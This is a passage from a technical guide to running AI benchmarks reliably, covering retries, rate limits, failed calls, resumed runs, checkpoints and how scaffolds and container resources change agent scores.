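Users can change all of these numbers. Suppose a provider can handle 70 of the evaluator's requests at a time. Rounded to whole requests, the limit changes as follows:

| Limit | Provider's response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No problems | Double |
| 40 | No problems | Double |
| 80 | Status 429 | Cut to 0.8 of 80 |
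| 64 | No problems | Add 5% |
| 67 | No problems | Add 5% |
| 70 | No problems | Add 5% |
| 74 | Status 429 | Cut to 0.8 of 74 |
| 59 | No problems | Add 5% |

The limit then climbs to 71, falls to 57 and climbs again, so it keeps testing how much the provider can handle.

The 15-second wait prevents the controller from overreacting. At a limit of 80, ten of the requests exceed what the provider allows, so ten 429 replies may arrive almost together. If each reply cut the limit, the limit would fall to $80 \times 0.8^{10}$, or about 9, and the minimum of 10 would apply. With the wait, the limit falls only to 64.

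After a server error (status code 500 or above), a timeout or a network error, Inspect pauses the limit's growth but doesn't cut the limit. These errors usually come from a fault unrelated to how many requests the evaluator sends, so sending fewer wouldn't help. Cutting the limit would also slow the run after the fault ended, since undoing one cut takes about five rounds of growth. Inspect doesn't count a call that succeeds only after a retry toward growth, because it isn't evidence that the provider can handle more requests. It also ignores answers from the response cache.

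This distinction works only if providers use the status codes consistently. Moonshot AI and Cloudflare return 503, normally a server error, when they are overloaded. Inspect has treated a 503 from either provider as a rate limit since version 0.3.249 (July 20, 2026), according to the UK AI Security Institute.

Some evaluators prefer a fixed limit on parallel requests. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how individual answers change between versions of GPT, kept the limit at 36 for every model. On an evaluator's own engine, where server load can change the text, a fixed limit removes one difference between runs. It helps less with a provider, because other customers also affect the load. When the limit varies, Inspect logs every change, so an evaluator can at least check whether it varied similarly in two runs.

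### How long to wait before a retry

After a failed call, the harness waits and sends the same request again. With exponential backoff, it doubles the wait after each failure. Inspect starts at 3 seconds and never waits longer than 30 minutes, so the wait before retry $n$, in seconds, is

$$w_n = \min(3 \times 2^{n-1},\ 1800)$$

By default, Inspect retries without limit after errors it classes as recoverable. The fifth wait between attempts is 48 seconds and the tenth is 1,536 seconds, or about 26 minutes. The first ten waits add up to 51 minutes, so a single question can hold up an otherwise finished run for an hour or more. If the provider recovers just after the ninth failure, Inspect still waits almost 13 minutes before it tries again.

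If 50 requests fail together and are all retried exactly 3 seconds later, they may overload the provider again. Jitter, a random amount added to each wait, spreads the retries out. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test tasks for agents, retries up to five times, waiting a random 2 to 4 seconds multiplied by the attempt number. The paper calls this exponential backoff, but the waits grow linearly and add up to a minute at most. That is probably enough for a brief rate limit but not for an outage.

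Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. The OpenAI and Anthropic libraries retry a failed call twice by default, so each attempt by the harness can send three requests. If the harness allows ten retries, it makes up to 11 attempts, and the provider may receive

$$(10+1) \times (2+1) = 33$$

requests for one question. The harness sees only 11 failures, so its count of retries understates how often the service failed. Even the meaning of "ten retries" can change between versions. Before version 0.3.248 (July 17, 2026), Inspect counted the first attempt as a retry, so a user who allowed one retry got none.

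### Provider batch interfaces

Some providers offer a batch interface, which accepts a large set of requests and returns the answers later. (These batches are different from the ones an inference engine forms.) According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Batch Mode*, using a batch interface typically halves the price and comes with higher rate limits. Most batches finish within an hour, but some take up to 24 hours, so this option suits evaluators who can wait for their results.

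Inspect can use the batch interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Together AI. It collects requests until it has 100 or until 15 seconds have passed, sends them as one batch, and checks every 15 seconds whether the answers are ready. It then matches each answer to its question.

Batches suit benchmarks with one or two calls per question. In an agent task, the model needs the result of each step before it can take the next one. A task with 30 steps therefore needs 30 batches in sequence, which would take 30 hours if each batch took an hour.

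Batch requests are cheaper, but they may test the model under different conditions. Google's batch interface doesn't support web search or thinking (its name for reasoning), so a Gemini score from a batch run may not be comparable with one from ordinary requests. If a provider has no batch interface, Inspect ignores the batch option and sends normal requests at the normal price.

### Four ways to treat a failed call

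Some calls may keep failing, or the evaluator may not want to retry forever. There are four common ways to treat them:

- Retry until the call succeeds.
- Count the question as wrong.
- Drop the question and average over the rest.
- Stop the run and report no score until someone has fixed the problem.

Suppose a model would get 80% of 1,000 questions right if every call succeeded, but 50 of the calls (5%) fail. The failures fall on harder questions, and the model would have got 30 of those 50 (60%) right. It therefore gets 770 of the other 950 right.

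| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Retry until it succeeds | (770 + 30) / 1,000 | 80.0% |
| Count as wrong | 770 / 1,000 | 77.0% |
| Drop | 770 / 950 | 81.1% |
| Stop the run | None | None |

More generally, let $a$ be the true accuracy, $f$ the share of calls that fail and $b$ the accuracy the model would have had on the failed questions. Counting failures as wrong lowers the score by $fb$. Dropping them changes it by

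$$\frac{f(a-b)}{1-f}$$

This is zero if the failed questions are as easy as the rest, which is plausible when an outage hits whichever requests are in flight. If the failed questions are harder than the rest, dropping them raises the score. As with truncated answers, the number of failures bounds the true score even if $b$ is unknown. Here the true score is between 77.0% (all 50 questions wrong) and 82.0% (all right).

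*What Aggregate Scores Miss* retried failed calls until every question had an answer, and counted refusals and truncated or wrongly formatted answers as failures of the model. Epoch AI also resolves errors before it publishes a score on its benchmarking hub, except in pathological cases.

Inspect stops the run at the first question that fails with an error, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*. Users can instead allow a certain number or share of failures, and Inspect then drops the failed questions by default. With a 10% limit, a run of 1,000 questions could lose 99 and still finish. If the model got 721 of the other 901 right, Inspect would report 80.0%, although the score on all 1,000 questions could be anywhere from 72.1% to 82.0%. Inspect can also score whatever the model had produced before the error, which usually has the same effect as counting the question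 as wrong.

The right way to score a failed call also depends on the purpose of the run. *QuickScope* (2026) searches for questions that a model finds hard, and counts timeouts and unreadable answers as correct so that technical failures don't register as hard questions. This rule would be unsuitable for measuring accuracy, since a model that never answered would score 100%.

Retrying until a call succeeds is usually the best choice, but it biases the results if failures are related to the answer. Suppose a bug crashes an agent whenever it takes a wrong approach to a task. If the harness restarts the task after every crash, the agent gets new attempts only when it was doing badly. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends comparing the results of retried questions with the rest.

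A "repair" retry gives the model even more help. *MathlibPR* (2026) tests whether models can predict which proposed changes to a mathematics library its maintainers accepted. If a plain model's answer had the wrong structure, the harness could show it that answer and the error message and ask again, up to twice. The agents in the same study, Codex and Claude Code, did not get these retries, so a comparison between the plain models and the agents partly reflects this difference.

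### Timeouts fall on long answers

A timeout limits how long the harness waits for a response. Models tend to write longer answers to hard questions, and longer answers take more time, so timeouts are a likely source of the bias in the example above.

Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Puzzling-Bench*, on 255 text puzzles with a limit of 600 seconds per call. They excluded failed calls from the score, then reran some of them. Kimi K3's score fell from 65.0% to 62.9% after it answered 12 more puzzles, and Grok 4.7's fell from 55.0% to 50.6% after it answered 26 more. Given the number of calls that still failed, these scores imply that Kimi K3 solved only about 3 of those 12 puzzles and Grok 4.7 about 4 of those 26.

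Failed calls still affect the published ranking. Kimi K3 has a final score of 60.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.0%, but it has no answer for 26 of the 255 puzzles, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol answered them all. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower Kimi K3 to 54.5%. It would have to solve 14 of the 26 to tie with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much higher rate than on the puzzles it recovered. The sample is too small to say which model is better at puzzles, but Kimi K3's lead probably comes from dropping the failures. This check is possible because Sharma and colleagues publish the number of failed calls for each model.

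Counting timeouts as wrong makes the score depend on the speed of the service. *DAR* (2026) ran models in several scaffolds on tasks that require applying rules. Closed models failed in 0.7% of trials, but open models failed in 27.8% of trials with one scaffold, mostly because they exceeded the time limit. A faster server might have removed much of that difference.

Evaluators can also cause timeouts by setting their limit on parallel requests too high. Suppose an engine produces 4,000 tokens per second in total. With 50 parallel requests, each gets 80 tokens per second, and an answer of 30,000 tokens takes 375 seconds. With 100, the same answer takes 750 seconds and exceeds a 600-second timeout, so the call fails even if the answer would have been correct.

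Retrying after a timeout doesn't necessarily remove the bias. If a model gives a long answer to a question half the time, and its long answers are right 30% of the time and its short ones 70%, its true accuracy is 50%. But if only the short answers finish in time, retrying until a call succeeds gives a measured accuracy of 70%.

It's better to set a time limit that a working call rarely reaches. The limit doesn't have to be the same for every system. *MathlibPR* allowed Codex 900 seconds per question and Claude Code 300, but no completed Codex run took longer than 300 seconds, so the extra time gave Codex no additional answers. Inspect can also stop and retry a call when a streamed answer, which arrives piece by piece, makes no progress for a set time. This catches dead connections without cutting off a long answer that is still arriving.

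Some time limits come from software the evaluator never configured. Until version 0.3.261 of Inspect (August 30, 2026), Mistral's library cut off any answer that took longer than 5 seconds. Most libraries also allow only 5 seconds to open a connection. A harness busy with heavy computation may detect too late that the connection has opened, so Inspect allows 60 seconds.

An agent's time limit may include time spent waiting for the provider. If a question has a 15-minute limit and one of its calls fails eight times in a row, Inspect's backoff alone takes almost 13 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* explains that Inspect still scores a question that reaches its limit, nearly always as incorrect, so a rate limit can cause a question to be marked wrong. Inspect therefore offers a "working limit" that excludes time spent on retries or waiting for a connection. This limit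 can miss some of an agent's work, so it is best combined with an ordinary time limit.

### Empty answers and failed judges

A call can also fail partway through an answer, after the service has returned a success status. Before version 0.3.264 (September 16, 2026), Inspect could fail the question or keep the truncated text when this happened with Amazon Bedrock, Groq, Mistral or Azure AI. It now retries the call.

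If a response contains no text, Inspect scores the question as incorrect and records the reason as "no_response". An answer without the required format gets a different reason, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The recorded reason doesn't change the score, but it helps explain it. Suppose two models both score 70%. Model A gave wrong answers to the other 30% of questions, while model B gave wrong answers to 10% and returned nothing for 20%. If B's empty answers came from a faulty service and B would have done equally well on those questions, its true accuracy is 87.5%. If B used up its tokens on reasoning, 70% is its true accuracy at that token limit.

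When a judge model grades the answers, its calls can also fail. If one of Inspect's built-in judges returns a verdict that the harness can't read, Inspect drops the question, because the failure isn't evidence about the tested model. When questions are repeated, the default average can make missing grades hard to notice. The UK AI Security Institute explains that a question with one correct repeat and one ungraded repeat scores 1 and counts as fully graded. If the judge's call raises an error instead, and the evaluator has told Inspect to retry failed questions, Inspect may run the whole question again, giving the tested model a new attempt.

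*ClawEnvKit* gives a neutral score of 0.5 if the judge takes longer than 30 seconds. This moves the scores of good and bad models closer together. If 10% of the judge's calls time out, a model that would average 0.9 without timeouts gets 0.86, and one that would average 0.3 gets 0.32.

### When parallel requests share data

Requests that run at the same time can also interfere with one another inside the harness. This happens when they share state, meaning data that more than one of them can read or change. The UK AI Security Institute fixed several such faults in Inspect in September and October 2026:

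| Version | Date | What could go wrong with parallel requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.262 | September 2 | One question received another question's tools |
| 0.3.273 | September 29 | The wrong model graded answers when several models took the same benchmark |
| 0.3.277 | October 6 | Hugging Face's library used the first request's model and settings for the others |
| 0.3.277 | October 6 | One request's headers applied to a whole provider batch |
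| 0.3.277 | October 6 | A Perplexity response got another response's citations and token counts |

The Hugging Face fault that affected temperature could also cause the wrong model to answer a request. Suppose an evaluator tests two local models in parallel, and model A gets 80% of the questions right and model B 60%. If A answered a quarter of the requests meant for B, B would appear to score 65%.

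Headers are extra fields sent with a request, and some turn on experimental features. If one request in a provider batch of 100 turned on such a feature, the other 99 could get it too. Inspect now puts requests with different headers in separate batches.

The grading fault affected benchmarks where each model grades its own answers if the evaluator hasn't chosen a separate judge. If model A were a strict grader and also graded model B's answers, B's score would fall even though its answers were the same.

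These faults can occur without raising an error because each step is valid on its own. The model receives a proper request and returns readable text, and the number of answers matches the number of questions. Developers can also miss these faults because they often debug with a single question, which leaves no other requests to mix it up with. Another fault fixed in version 0.3.277 was easier to notice, because when one request renewed an expired key, other requests to OpenAI or Anthropic could fail.

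Running a benchmark once with one request at a time and once with many would reveal a large effect, but it's a weak test for a small one because server load can change the answers anyway. A better test is to send parallel requests whose correct results are easy to tell apart. For example, an evaluator could ask a local model for a long story 20 times at once, limiting ten of the requests to 5 tokens and the other ten to 50. If any story with the 5-token limit is longer than that, or any with the 50-token limit stops at 5, settings have leaked between requests.

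For a model behind a network interface, a small fake server can return the model name, settings, headers and question number it received, so that the test can check each reply against its request. The test has to use the harness's real adapter, because a fake model inside the harness would bypass the code that contained the Hugging Face fault. For grading, the evaluator can run two fake grading models at the same time, one that marks every answer correct and one that marks every answer wrong. The resulting scores should be 100% and 0%.

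## Stopping and resuming a run

Retries deal with single failed calls, but sometimes a whole run stops because the machine runs out of memory, the account runs out of credit or someone presses Ctrl+C. Resuming means continuing the interrupted run while keeping the results already finished. If a run of 1,000 questions stops after 600, the harness runs the other 400 and averages all 1,000 results.

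Resuming a run differs from a retry, which resends one request after a technical failure, and from a repeat, which deliberately reruns a finished question and keeps both results. It also differs from replaying answers from a response cache, which scores all 1,000 questions again. A resumed run skips the 600 finished questions and keeps their old scores.

### What has to match

A resumed score is sound only if the finished part and the new part come from the same procedure. Otherwise it is a weighted average of two procedures. If a share $w$ of the questions comes from the first part, and the two procedures have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the expected score is

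$$S = w\,a_1 + (1-w)\,a_2$$

Suppose an evaluator notices many truncated answers after 600 of 1,000 questions, stops the run, doubles the token limit and resumes with the remaining 400. If the model gets 70% right under the old limit and 80% under the new one, the combined score is 74%, which isn't the model's score under either limit.

The table lists what has to match. The dated examples come from the UK AI Security Institute's changelog for Inspect.

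| What has to match | How it can differ in the second part |
|---|---|
| Question IDs | A new shuffle gives the same ID to another question |
| Dataset version | The maintainers add or correct questions |
| Prompt code | Inspect 0.3.278 (October 9, 2026) changed the order of text and images in some prompts |
| Settings | The evaluator raises the token limit |
| Model version | DeepSeek now serves V4.1 Flash under the retired name of V4 Flash |
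| Grader and scoring code | Inspect 0.3.270 (September 25, 2026) began counting repeated words in F1 |
| Environment for agents | Someone installs a missing package |

Some changes made before resuming a run are harmless. For example, if too many simultaneous requests caused the failure, the evaluator can resume with fewer, which at most changes the load on the server.

The model version is the hardest item to check, because the name in the log can stay the same when the model changes. Rerunning some finished questions before resuming is a better test than comparing accuracy before and after the interruption, since the questions that finish first are often easier. Suppose the model solved 70 of 100 finished questions the first time and solves 84 now, with 18 going from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven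 would occur only about once in 230 times. The evaluator should then restart the run from the beginning.

### How Inspect keeps and matches finished questions

Inspect writes finished questions to its log in groups during the run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, a log's status shows how the run ended. After an ordinary error, the log contains every finished question. If the process stops suddenly, the status stays at "started" and the log may be missing the latest questions, but Inspect keeps them in a separate database for three days. Someone who resumes the run after that may have to pay for those questions again.

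The command `inspect eval-retry` takes an old log and creates a new one with the same task ID. It reads the model's address, the sandbox and other settings from the old log, and runs the benchmark's code from the file that the log names. If someone has edited that file since, the remaining questions use the edited code.

An eval set does the same for a group of benchmarks and models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Eval Sets* explains that each set should have its own log folder. When the user issues the same command again, Inspect uses the arguments that created each benchmark to match it to the logs in the folder, then runs only what is missing. By default, it retries failed benchmarks up to ten times. The user can also add a model or more repeats later. Repeats added months later may differ from the earlier ones because the model version has changed, so the difference is poor evidence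 of how random the model's answers are.

Within a benchmark, Inspect matches questions by ID and repeat number. If the dataset has no IDs, Inspect numbers the questions in order, so this matching fails if the order changes. Suppose a run stops after questions 1 to 600 of 1,000, and the benchmark's code shuffles the questions differently on the second start. Inspect then runs the questions now numbered 601 to 1,000. On average, the model has already answered 240 of those 400, so the finished run counts 240 questions twice and omits another 240. The score may still look normal, since each answer is paired with the correct reference answer.

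Inspect doesn't reuse answers if it detects its own shuffle function, but it can't detect every other way of shuffling. For example, until August 11, 2026, one of its own data loaders assigned different IDs each time if it used automatic IDs and shuffled without a seed. The UK AI Security Institute says this silently corrupted resumed eval sets. The fix changed the IDs once more, so the institute advised users not to upgrade in the middle of a run.

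An operator can end a benchmark early and have Inspect score what it has so far. Until September 3, 2026, an eval set treated the resulting log as finished, so the questions still queued never ran.

### Three fixes from September and October 2026

In Inspect, a "role" assigns a model to a job such as grading. Before September 16, `eval-retry` didn't reliably reuse the roles from the original log, including those set by the benchmark. If no model has the grader role, Inspect's built-in model-graded scorers can fall back on the tested model. For example, the assigned grader might accept 70% of a model's answers, while the model accepts 85% of its own. If the run stops halfway and the model grades the second half itself, the score is 77.5% instead of 70%. `eval-retry` now keeps the roles in the log.

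The second fix concerns datasets that grow. Since September 25, if a dataset contains all its old questions plus some new ones, and the IDs are stable, an eval set runs only the new ones. Otherwise it runs everything again. This saves money, but a stable ID doesn't guarantee that the question's text is unchanged. The new score also isn't comparable with the old one. If a model solved 400 of 500 questions and then solves 50 of 100 harder additions, its score falls from 80% to 75% although the model hasn't changed. A fair comparison therefore requires running every model on the added questions.

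The third fix concerns the sandbox where an agent works. Until October 21, a resumed eval set used the sandbox named in the old log. It now uses the one the benchmark currently specifies, as a user who reissues the command would expect. But if the benchmark changed in between, the two parts of the run won't match. For example, if the old sandbox lacked a compiler and the new one has it, the finished questions come from a harder version of the benchmark than the rest. The old behavior would have kept the run consistent, though with a faulty sandbox. To get a sound score for the repaired benchmark, the evaluator has to rerun every question.

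### Checkpoints inside long questions

An agent may work on one question for hours, so an interruption can waste a lot of work if only finished questions are saved. A checkpoint saves the state of an unfinished question. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Checkpointing* describes three parts of a checkpoint: the agent's state, such as its messages; chosen folders in the sandbox; and the question's history and stored data. By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint after every 500,000 tokens, once the agent finishes its current turn. After a crash, Inspect creates a fresh sandbox, restores the folders and continues from the last checkpoint.

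Resuming a run doesn't restore programs that were running when it stopped. If the agent had started a web server in the background, the restored conversation still shows the server as running, but it no longer is. Inspect also never saves folders named ".cache". A resumed question can therefore be harder than an uninterrupted one, so the scores of resumed and uninterrupted questions are worth comparing.

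Resuming could also make a question easier. Until August 30, 2026, it reset the agent's token, cost and time usage to zero. With a limit of 2 million tokens, a last checkpoint at 1.5 million and a crash at 1.9 million, the agent could use another 2 million after resuming, for a total of 3.5 million in the restored conversation. It now gets the 500,000 left at the checkpoint. The 400,000 tokens used between the checkpoint and the crash don't count, which seems fair because the agent has lost that work. Checkpoints from older versions still resume with a full budget.

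METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, runs Inspect through its own system, Hawk. By default, Hawk's checkpoints don't include sandbox files, so the folders a benchmark needs must be listed in its configuration. Otherwise, the restored agent's history may refer to a program it wrote that no longer exists. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* warns that most agents don't support checkpoints yet and that checkpointing fails silently with them, so users should test the feature on a short run.

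METR lists which parts of a configuration users can change before resuming. Scorers, limits and the model's configuration are "safe", while the agent, the number of repeats and the saved folders are not. Hawk doesn't check the changes, so an incompatible one fails only when Inspect tries to use it. "Safe" means only that the checkpoint will load. The score may still be unsound, because a new token limit gives the remaining questions a different budget, and a new scorer doesn't apply to questions already finished. After repairing a scorer, the evaluator should use it to score every answer again.

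### One benchmark on several workers

A large benchmark can also run on several machines at once. In Inspect, each worker runs some of the questions and writes its own log, called a shard, and a command merges the shards into one log. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log*, users should give this command the same options as the workers, including the model, the grader and the number of repeats. If questions are missing, the command fails unless the user explicitly allows an incomplete result, and that result doesn't get the status "success".

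When workers run parts of an evaluation at the same time, the parts have to match just as the parts of a resumed run do. NVIDIA's *Distributed Evaluation* describes how NeMo Evaluator divides 14,000 questions among 16 workers, 875 each. In any harness that divides questions by position, all workers must use the same order. If four workers each shuffle the dataset differently and take their own quarter, the chance that none of them runs a particular question is $(3/4)^4$, or 32%. The merged log would contain the right number of results but only about 68% of the questions.

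NeMo Evaluator can't combine this division with its automatic resume. If one worker fails, NVIDIA recommends having the cluster's job scheduler restart that worker's task.

### Resuming from a response cache

lmms-eval can recover an interrupted run through its response cache if the user starts the whole run again. A repaired scorer then applies to every answer, whereas an Inspect retry keeps the old scores.

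The cache leaves out answers sampled above temperature 0, so an interrupted run at temperature 0.7 has to start over. Inspect's log can preserve sampled answers and long agent conversations because it indexes them by question and repeat. A log is therefore more useful for repeated sampling or agents, though a cache with a complete key is probably safer for a benchmark with one deterministic request per question.

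LangSmith, LangChain's evaluation service, offers a narrower method. LangChain's *How to retry failed runs in experiments (Python only)* describes leaving runs that ended in an error out of the results, then finding the missing examples and running only those. This is reasonable as long as "failed" means a technical error, because retrying wrong answers as well would bias the score.

### Reruns that depend on the score

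Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each question. If the evaluator reruns every failure once and keeps the new result, the expected score is

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.91$$

Few people would report 91% as the score of a single attempt. A milder version is easier to miss. The evaluator reads the failures, decides that a tenth of them look like technical faults, and reruns those. If the faults weren't real, the score becomes

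$$0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.721$$

The bias of 2.1 points is larger than the standard error on 1,000 questions (about 1.4 points), and it doesn't shrink with more questions. On 10,000 questions, the standard error is only about 0.5 points, so the inflated score would look precise.

More generally, if the evaluator reruns a random share $r$ of the failures, and $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving question $i$, the score rises by $r$ times the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Questions the model always or never solves add nothing. Suppose the model always solves 60% of the questions, never solves 20%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Its accuracy is still 70%, but rerunning every failure raises the score to only 75%. So the size of the bias depends on the model as well as on the evaluator's choices.

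The decision to rerun a question must not depend on its score. If a model's expected score is 70% and the evaluator reruns a random tenth of all questions and keeps the new results, the expected score is still 70%.

Reading failures is still a good way to find real faults, but the evaluator then has to look for the same fault among the successes. Suppose 40 sandboxes had no network connection, and the model solved 10 of those questions anyway. Rerunning all 40 gives 28 correct answers on average. Rerunning only the 30 failures gives 21 on average, which brings the total to 31 with the 10 earlier successes. The search also has to cover every model in the comparison, because evaluators tend to read their own model's failures more carefully than those of its competitors.

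Inspect lets evaluators mark questions as invalid and records who did so, when and, optionally, why, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*. The next run of an eval set repeats those questions, and since September 16 it has started them from scratch instead of from a checkpoint. An evaluator can also exclude a question from the average, and Inspect keeps the earlier score in its history. Readers can use these records to check for biased choices, though the records don't prevent them. For example, if the model had failed all 30 questions that an evaluator marked as invalid, a reader should check whether any questions it passed had the same fault.

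Some evaluators count a crash as a failure by the agent, and Inspect can score questions that crashed. But if there are enough errors for Inspect to mark the whole benchmark as failed, an eval set automatically runs the crashed questions again. Evaluators who want crashes to count also need to turn off that error threshold.

### Timeouts and unfinished questions

Timeouts happen mostly on hard questions, so rerunning all of them can raise the average score even if the evaluator never looks at the scores. For example, a model might solve 640 of 800 easy questions, none of which time out. On each of another 200 hard questions, an attempt might have a 50% chance of timing out and a 20% chance of solving the question.

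| Treatment of timeouts | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 640 + 40 | 68% |
| Rerun once, then count as wrong | 640 + 60 | 70% |
| Rerun until the attempt finishes | 640 + 80 | 72% |

The first row measures what the model can do within the time limit in one attempt. In the other rows, it gets extra attempts, but only on hard questions. If the limit is part of the benchmark, a timeout is a result and the evaluator shouldn't rerun it. Inspect treats its own per-question limits this way and keeps the result when the run resumes. If a slow server caused the timeouts, the cleanest solution is to raise the limit and rerun all the questions. The evaluator should choose the rule before the run and use it for every model.

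Stopping and restarting a run can also bias the score, even if the reason for stopping has nothing to do with the model. Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed after 2 minutes, while the other half get stuck and fail after 20. At any moment, about 91% of the attempts in progress are stuck, because those attempts last ten times as long. If a power failure interrupts 50 questions, about 45 would have failed and 5 would have succeeded. Starting all 50 again gives about 25 successes, which raises the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about 2 percentage points. Checkpoints reduce this bias because a stuck agent continues from its saved state instead of getting a fresh attempt.

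Some agents hang on the same few questions every time. By default, Inspect reruns questions that were in progress when the process died, so if the operator keeps killing the process, the run may never finish. The operator can instead have Inspect record the unfinished questions as errors and close the log, and can limit how many it records this way so that an outage affecting most questions isn't mistaken for a few stuck ones. The closed log has the status "success" even though its average leaves those questions out, so readers need to know how many were left out.

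## Benchmarks in which the model acts as an agent

Crashes and time limits matter most when the model works as an agent, because each question is a task that takes many steps on a live machine. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives the model a software repository and a description of a bug. The model searches the files, edits the code and runs programs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a share of the machine's memory and processor time. The harness then runs tests on the repository, so the score depends on the final state of the container. Similarly, in Anthropic's example, an agent that reports booking a flight succeeds only if the reservation is in the database.

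The score therefore also depends on the scaffold, which supplies the model's tools and prompts, and on the machine's memory, speed and network access.

### How much the scaffold changes the score

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. (Epoch AI writes "11%" and "15%", but The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports percentage points.) Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, list a similar gap for the older GPT-4o, which scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. In their own runs, some models often failed because they couldn't call the scaffold's tools correctly. Some scaffolds also generate several solutions and pick one, so part of a gap can come from extra attempts.

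Chance alone can produce smaller gaps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

The broadest comparison of scaffolds comes from Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks, with the same files and scoring rules each time. Each task has several parts, and the score is the average share of credit earned. These are the lowest and highest scores for five of the models:

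| Model | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.8 (Codex) | 69.9 (Goose) | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.9 (Nanobot) | 68.3 (Codex) | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

For nine of the ten models, the gap was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the gap is chance. Nanobot also did badly with most models, and without it the gaps for the three GPT-5.6 models shrink to about 3 points.

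Qwen's gap of 39.2 points is far too large to be due to chance. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so a model has to read them through the command line. Other models did this, but Qwen kept calling a "read" tool that didn't exist. Yao and colleagues found such calls on 33 of the 261 Qwen tasks they inspected, which could explain at most about 13 points of the gap. In other cases, Qwen worked out the key decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan.

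Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, compared fewer scaffolds on many more benchmarks. Harbor is a harness that converts each benchmark to a common format with an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. They tested every model with two scaffolds: Terminus-2, which was common to all the models, and its developer's own, which was Codex for GPT, Claude Code for Claude and Gemini CLI for Gemini.

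They then estimated the separate effects of model and scaffold, controlling for benchmark difficulty. The best and worst models were 45.1 points apart and the best and worst scaffolds 8.7, so they conclude that the model matters much more. But the 45.1 points separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from GPT-5 nano, a very small model that few people would consider as an alternative. The three developers' strongest models in the study differ by at most 10.6 points, which is close to the 8.7 points between scaffolds.

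The estimates imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 10.6 points when both use Terminus-2. When each uses its developer's scaffold, the lead is 2.4 points, because Codex helps GPT-5.4 much more than Gemini CLI helps Gemini. These figures may understate the scaffold's effect on agent tasks, because the 54 benchmarks include question sets such as GPQA-Diamond, where tools matter less, and 13 of the 54 are close to saturation.

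On Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 difficult tasks from these benchmarks, GPT-5.5 solved 23 tasks (28.0%) with Codex and 16 (19.5%) with Terminus-2. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are few tasks and the results come from a single run.

Codex has an advantage over Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, without tools for images or the web, but other scaffolds did better with GPT models. Among the seven scaffolds in Harness-Bench, Codex ranked sixth with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and fifth with Luna, although it ranked first with both DeepSeek models.

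### Memory, processors and the network

Scores can also change when the model, scaffold and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

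The software that runs containers has two settings for memory: a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike was fatal. The leaderboard's service allowed containers to exceed the recommendation temporarily. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit:

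| Resources | Container errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided error had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would still need another explanation. Anthropic attributes this remaining gain to the model being able to use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large packages.

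The memory limit can favor one model over another. On a task about fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. A generous limit allows both approaches.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, based on ten runs of each of 227 problems. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for its other models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously. It recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

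Published evaluations often differ in the processors and memory they provide. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports giving each task 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. Shi and colleagues ran the same benchmark, also with Harbor and Terminus-2, but their default service allowed at most 4 processors and 8 GB.

Network access can affect results because the online software that tasks depend on can change. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine of these had changed because they depended on something online, and eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution. Agents can also find fixes for public software bugs online. When the coding-tool company Cursor restricted internet access and hid the repositories' later history, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

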